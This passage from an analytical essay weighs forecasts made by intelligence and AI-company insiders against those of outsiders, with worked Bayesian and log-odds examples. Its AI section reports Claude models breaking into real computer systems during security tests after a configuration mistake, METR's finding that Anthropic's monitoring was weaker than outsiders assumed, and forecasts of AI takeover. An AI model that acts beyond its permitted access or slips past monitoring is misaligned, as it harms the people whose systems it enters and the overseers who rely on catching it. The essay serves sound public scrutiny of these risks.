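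This is one man's account, published more than 30 years after the conversation, and Ellsberg had by then become a famous opponent of secrecy. But he described something he had seen in himself and his colleagues, and it fits RAND's mistake over the missile gap. Outsiders may well know more about subjects such as a country's politics or the mood of its people, so a reader of secret files who dismisses them loses their knowledge as well as their criticism.

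### When secret facts should help

Secret information improves a forecast when it would be much less likely to exist if the forecast were wrong, and when outsiders can't find or infer it. Evidence of imminent military action often meets both conditions. By then a leader has usually decided to act, and carrying out the decision requires orders, fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, all of which leave evidence that intelligence agencies can intercept or photograph. There is also less time for events to change the leader's mind. A forecaster predicting war 20 years ahead has no such decision or preparations to detect, and much more can change before then.

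The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, on 24 February 2022, are the best recent test. American officials began warning allies in autumn 2021, and in early November President Biden sent the CIA's director to Moscow to caution the Kremlin. In December the press reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive early in the new year with up to 175,000 troops. On 18 February, six days before the attack, Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The invasion went ahead despite the warnings, so this forecast can be scored, unlike the warnings about Kherson in autumn 2022.

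Outsiders could see much of the buildup. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and people near the railways posted videos of passing tanks. A few independent analysts concluded from such evidence that a major war was likely. Many others thought Putin was bluffing, which was reasonable because a convincing bluff would also require sending troops to the border. If troops at the border are equally likely in a bluff and in a real attack, seeing them should not change a forecast.

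Secret information helped to distinguish an attack from an exercise. American agencies had reportedly obtained parts of the Russian plan. In late January American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies toward the border, which a Ukrainian deputy defense minister denied. Moving blood with an army is a better sign of war than the donors the KGB watched in 1983, because blood spoils and an exercise seldom needs much of it. If moving blood is five times as likely before an attack as before an exercise, it raises a 30% forecast of an attack to 68%.

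The allies who doubted the warning were also insiders. French and German officials had their own intelligence and some of Washington's, and many of them still did not expect a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterward that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would be far too damaging for Russia. They were right about the damage but wrong to think it would deter Putin, much as the CIA's analysts had misjudged Khrushchev over Cuba. They also remembered that Washington had been just as sure of its intelligence on Iraq. The Americans seem to have had better evidence of Putin's intentions, but they did not always share its sources, which gave the allies some reason to discount it.

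The same American insiders were badly wrong about how the invasion would go. In early February General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion. Ukrainian forces held the city. American intelligence agencies had counted the Russian units accurately, but they underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight and overestimated how well the Russian army would perform. Putin knew the Russian war plan and apparently expected a quick victory too. He had prepared the invasion with a small circle of advisers, and many of his officials learned of it only when it began.

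## How much weight to give forecasts from inside AI companies

Like the American officials who warned of the invasion of Ukraine, staff at the leading AI companies have evidence that outsiders can't check. The companies keep it confidential, mainly for commercial reasons. For forecasts about AI, insiders are therefore people with authorised access to a company's confidential information.

### What staff know before the public

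AI companies' staff see new models first. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so for seven months only its staff and invited testers knew what the model could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, including an internal model, called only "Model 2," that Anthropic rated slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders therefore learned within weeks that the model existed but could not test it.

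Private opinions can also become public quickly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote a memo for colleagues and published a version of it about a month later as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He thought current models were pretty well aligned, meaning they mostly behave as people want, but he was very worried about later ones.

Outsiders can measure the pace of progress once models are on sale. Epoch AI, an independent research group, found from benchmark scores that the best models had improved almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. But outsiders can't see how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research inside the companies.

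Incidents can take the longest to become public. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had evidence of one case, from January 2026, for about seven months without knowing it. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the case. Staff found it in August only because they were assembling records to show METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the company disclosed it on 9 September.

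### Current forecasts

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail to reach that goal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2026 that models might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. These statements are partly plans, because both men can direct thousands of people toward making them true.

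Some outsiders now expect even faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

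Larger panels have forecast slower progress, though their forecasts are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, began questioning a standing panel of experts. It found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry employees and those of computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. Where the experts disagreed with superforecasters, they usually expected faster progress. These results suggest that company leaders' forecasts may not represent the industry's views, although most people in the industry have no access to a leading company's unreleased models.

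Forecasts of catastrophe vary much more. The superforecasters and AI specialists in the table took part in a tournament the institute ran in 2022.

| Forecaster | Access | Date | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Insider | By 2024 | Under 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid |
| Superforecasters | Outsiders | 2022 | 0.38%, extinction by 2100 |
| AI specialists | Mixed | 2022 | 3%, extinction by 2100 |
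| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Mixed | 2023 | 5%, extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google | Former insider | December 2024 | 10–20%, extinction within 30 years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Insider | September 2025 | 25%, things go "really, really badly" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly at OpenAI | Former insider | June 2024 | 70%, AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |

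The highest and lowest figures both come from people who had worked inside leading companies, and they differ by a factor of at least 7,000. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since Amodei's phrase covers much more than extinction. But LeCun and Kokotajlo would probably still disagree if asked the same question, so working at an AI company isn't enough to determine how dangerous AI is.

The most recent warning in this group has no probability attached. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 Christiano had put the total chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He has clearly become more worried about the near future, but "potentially" is no easier to score than the "serious possibility" in Sherman Kent's estimate.

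Polls of the public mostly measure the share of people who hold a view. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilization. A Pew survey published in April 2025 found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. The experts in that survey were more optimistic than the public, but the experts in the 2022 tournament feared extinction more than the superforecasters did.

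### Forecasts that have come due

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

He did not say whose code he meant. That October he said the 90% figure was now true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. It was false for the software industry as a whole, since the heads of Google and Microsoft had put the figure for their own companies at around 30% that spring. Reading his words as an 80% chance gives him a Brier score of 0.04 if he meant Anthropic's code and 0.64 if he meant the whole industry's.

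Amodei's 12-month forecast that AI "may" be writing essentially all code had not come true at Google DeepMind by October 2026, seven months after it came due. AI was then writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, a large majority but not essentially all of it, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Amodei's access helped him foresee what the models would be able to do, but it gave him little advantage in foreseeing how soon other people would use them, which he predicted less well.

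Several other forecasts have also come due.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Even "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | LeCun, January 2022 | OpenAI's models could answer such questions within about a year |
| AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | Elon Musk, who runs xAI, April 2024 | It had not happened by April 2026 |
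| Best AI score of about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 50% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% chance | Superforecasters, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
| The same: 8.6% chance | AI specialists, 2022 | It happened in July 2025 |
| AI to match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027 | Outsiders extending trends, by 2025 | It had roughly happened by July 2026 |

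Among insiders, Musk overestimated the pace of progress and LeCun underestimated it. The outsiders' errors on mathematics were all underestimates of progress. Both specialists and superforecasters thought the Olympiad result unlikely, but the specialists gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favors the specialists by 3.7 to 1.

Inside access would probably have helped with the MATH forecast only near the deadline. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50%, in the last days before the deadline. A Google employee who knew about it that month could have beaten every outsider. But the forecasters had answered the previous summer, when even Google's staff probably could not have known the result.

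Outsiders did best when they extended trends in public data. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) credits people who extend "lines on graphs" with predicting that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville (2026) admits in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he had doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

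Outsiders have also overestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that by August 2025 models would complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. GPT-5, released that month, reached that success rate only on tasks of a little over two hours. Kokotajlo wrote his most admired forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. He didn't need inside information to predict correctly that chatbots would become popular and that the US would restrict exports of AI chips.

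The 2022 tournament is better evidence than these famous forecasts because everyone answered the same questions. When the institute scored the first results in 2025, it found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. People who were more accurate on short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The specialists' better forecast for the Olympiad is a reason to trust them more on the speed of progress, but it gives little reason to prefer their 3% estimate of extinction risk to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

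### Private evidence in three cases from 2026

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers never intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything from it. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

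An outsider who had believed the public report would have reached the same conclusion, but because of the models' limited ability, which can't keep protecting people as models improve. Good monitoring can, so the private examples matter more to a forecast for 2027 than to one for July 2026.

The second case concerns how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The AI Futures Project then used the result to revise its forecasts. The main steps were these:

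1. METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
2. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.
3. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (The rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.)
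4. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They shortened their forecasts, and call METR's report the biggest single reason.

The revision was large, since Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had given only even odds of reaching the AI-researcher milestone before 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his median date for a lesser milestone, automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

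Anthropic already had a relevant estimate that month. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." An outsider could have taken that to mean 1.3 or 1.9. In the unpublished version, which METR read, Anthropic put the figure just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. For about three months, the company had an unpublished number that might have changed the best-known outside forecast.

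METR would not be surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, progress would be only about 1.24 times as fast with AI, which would justify a much smaller revision.

Most readers also have to take METR's reasons on trust. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. This warning matters because people tend to rate information more highly when they know it is secret, and here they can't read it and change their minds.

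*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) tried to check the result by reasoning. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling its overall pace through software alone means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that labor has to speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

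The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on her assumption about labor. If labor mattered twice as much as experiments, the required speed-up before the last adjustment would be about three to five times. Self-reports are also poor evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging their effect. METR (2026) similarly found in May that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk. METR agreed with the company that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key area of research. In that case, the company's private survey was weaker evidence than information from outside.

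Mowshowitz thinks that people should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace, without waiting for METR. The third case, Google, shows why that is difficult. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on automated research. Google DeepMind attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that a major factor in its recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

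The two statements can both be true. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people, and The News International reports that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. AI could also supply a growing share of progress while the overall pace stays the same, if progress by other means is getting harder. The difference in audience probably matters too. A safety report that found a large acceleration might oblige the lab to take new precautions, while an interview with the *Financial Times* reaches investors in a company that plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The written finding deserves more weight on the pace of research because it concerns a defined quantity, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

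### What carries over from the Cold War

Staff at each AI company can see their own company's models but have to guess about those of other companies. The Gaither Committee and RAND made their worst mistakes when they had this kind of partial access. An Anthropic researcher who sees the pace of progress double at Anthropic may conclude that the whole field is moving that fast, while a Google researcher may conclude from Google's models that it isn't.

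Prior opinions can also affect how people interpret the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes how some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Team B and the CIA likewise disagreed after reading the same files.

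The commercial stakes at AI companies are larger and more personal than the budgets that swayed the Air Force in 1948. Many employees own shares that would be worth far more if their forecasts of rapid progress came true. But these stakes don't always lead companies to exaggerate. Cotra notes that Anthropic, in the filing for its planned share sale, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Investors might take this as good news, but regulators might take it as a reason to intervene, and a company can be sued for misleading buyers of its shares.

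People also choose these jobs partly because of what they believe about AI. Someone who thinks AI will amount to little has less reason to join a leading AI company, and someone who thinks it will kill everyone may refuse to join or may leave. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million because he would not sign an agreement that barred him from criticizing the company, a condition OpenAI later dropped. His willingness to give up the money, like Ellsberg's refusal of a pension, is good evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right.

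AI forecasters get feedback faster than forecasters of nuclear war did. Amodei's forecast about code could be checked within six months, and some predictions can be checked every few weeks as new models come out. Insiders can therefore build a public record on capabilities, and readers can give less weight to those who always predict advances too early. Forecasts of catastrophe still get no such feedback, because the first clear result might be the catastrophe itself.

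The largest difference is that AI company leaders help decide the outcome. An American analyst in 1962 had to guess what Khrushchev would do, whereas Amodei has some control over how fast Anthropic builds. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down. If other companies agreed because they believed forecasts of a 2027 breakthrough, those forecasts might turn out to be wrong. If they refused, Anthropic's knowledge of its own intentions would be little help in forecasting what they would do.

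### A worked example

Suppose that outsiders put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 5% and insiders put it at 30%. (Both figures are invented.) One way to combine them is to average their log-odds:

1. Turn each probability into odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and a 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each, which gives −2.94 and −0.85.
3. Average the two using the chosen weights. With equal weights the result is −1.90.
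4. Turn the result back into a probability, which is about 13%.

| Weight on insiders | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One quarter | 8% |
| One half | 13% |
| Three quarters | 20% |
| All | 30% |

A plain average of the two probabilities would be 17.5%. Averaging log-odds gives a lower figure because it gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% counts about as much as going from 30% to 46%, since each roughly doubles the odds.

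The number of insiders who agree should matter much less than it seems to. An insider might start at 5%, like the outsiders, and then read an internal memo describing results that are about eight times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The insider's estimate should then rise to 30%. If ten colleagues read the same memo and agree, the estimate should still be 30%, because they all rely on the same evidence. If insiders instead found two independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the memo, the estimate should be about 78%, and with three it should be 97%. Someone who counts each colleague as a separate piece of evidence will therefore become nearly certain much too soon.

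Colleagues share memos, managers, lunch tables and reasons for having joined, so their forecasting errors can be correlated. If the errors of ten forecasters have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts reduces the error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would. At a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 3.6 independent forecasts. It is therefore better to combine the insiders' forecasts into one before deciding how much weight to give it, and to do the same for outsiders who read the same blogs.

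### When to give insiders more weight

Forecasts from AI company insiders deserve well over half the weight on what an unreleased model can do or how fast their own company's research is going, provided that they give numbers and have no strong reason to skew them. Insiders have seen the evidence, and the public will soon be able to check much of what they say. They have less of an advantage in forecasting how quickly other companies will adopt a tool.

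For catastrophe, the right weight to give insiders' forecasts is probably closer to a quarter than a half. Former and current insiders disagree by a factor of thousands, nobody has a track record to score, and people chose their employers partly for what they already believed. Outside crowds also have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. There is still good reason not to ignore insiders, because the study also found systematic bias in some very important areas, and outsiders repeatedly underestimated progress on mathematics.

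Forecasts from inside AI companies should get more weight when the companies let someone else check their evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff have close social ties to Anthropic's and that METR's access depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges is right about the access. The social ties are a fair concern, but those ties have not stopped METR from publishing findings that are awkward for Anthropic. METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models might already have crossed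 an early-warning threshold in July.

AI forecasters may soon allow a better test of how much private evidence helps. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, though nobody knows how far that skill extends to unusual ones. A company could ask the same AI system the same questions with and without access to its confidential files, and publish both sets of answers. For questions that resolve within a few months, the scores would show how much the files had helped, without the differences in career, friends and shareholdings that complicate comparisons between human insiders and outsiders.
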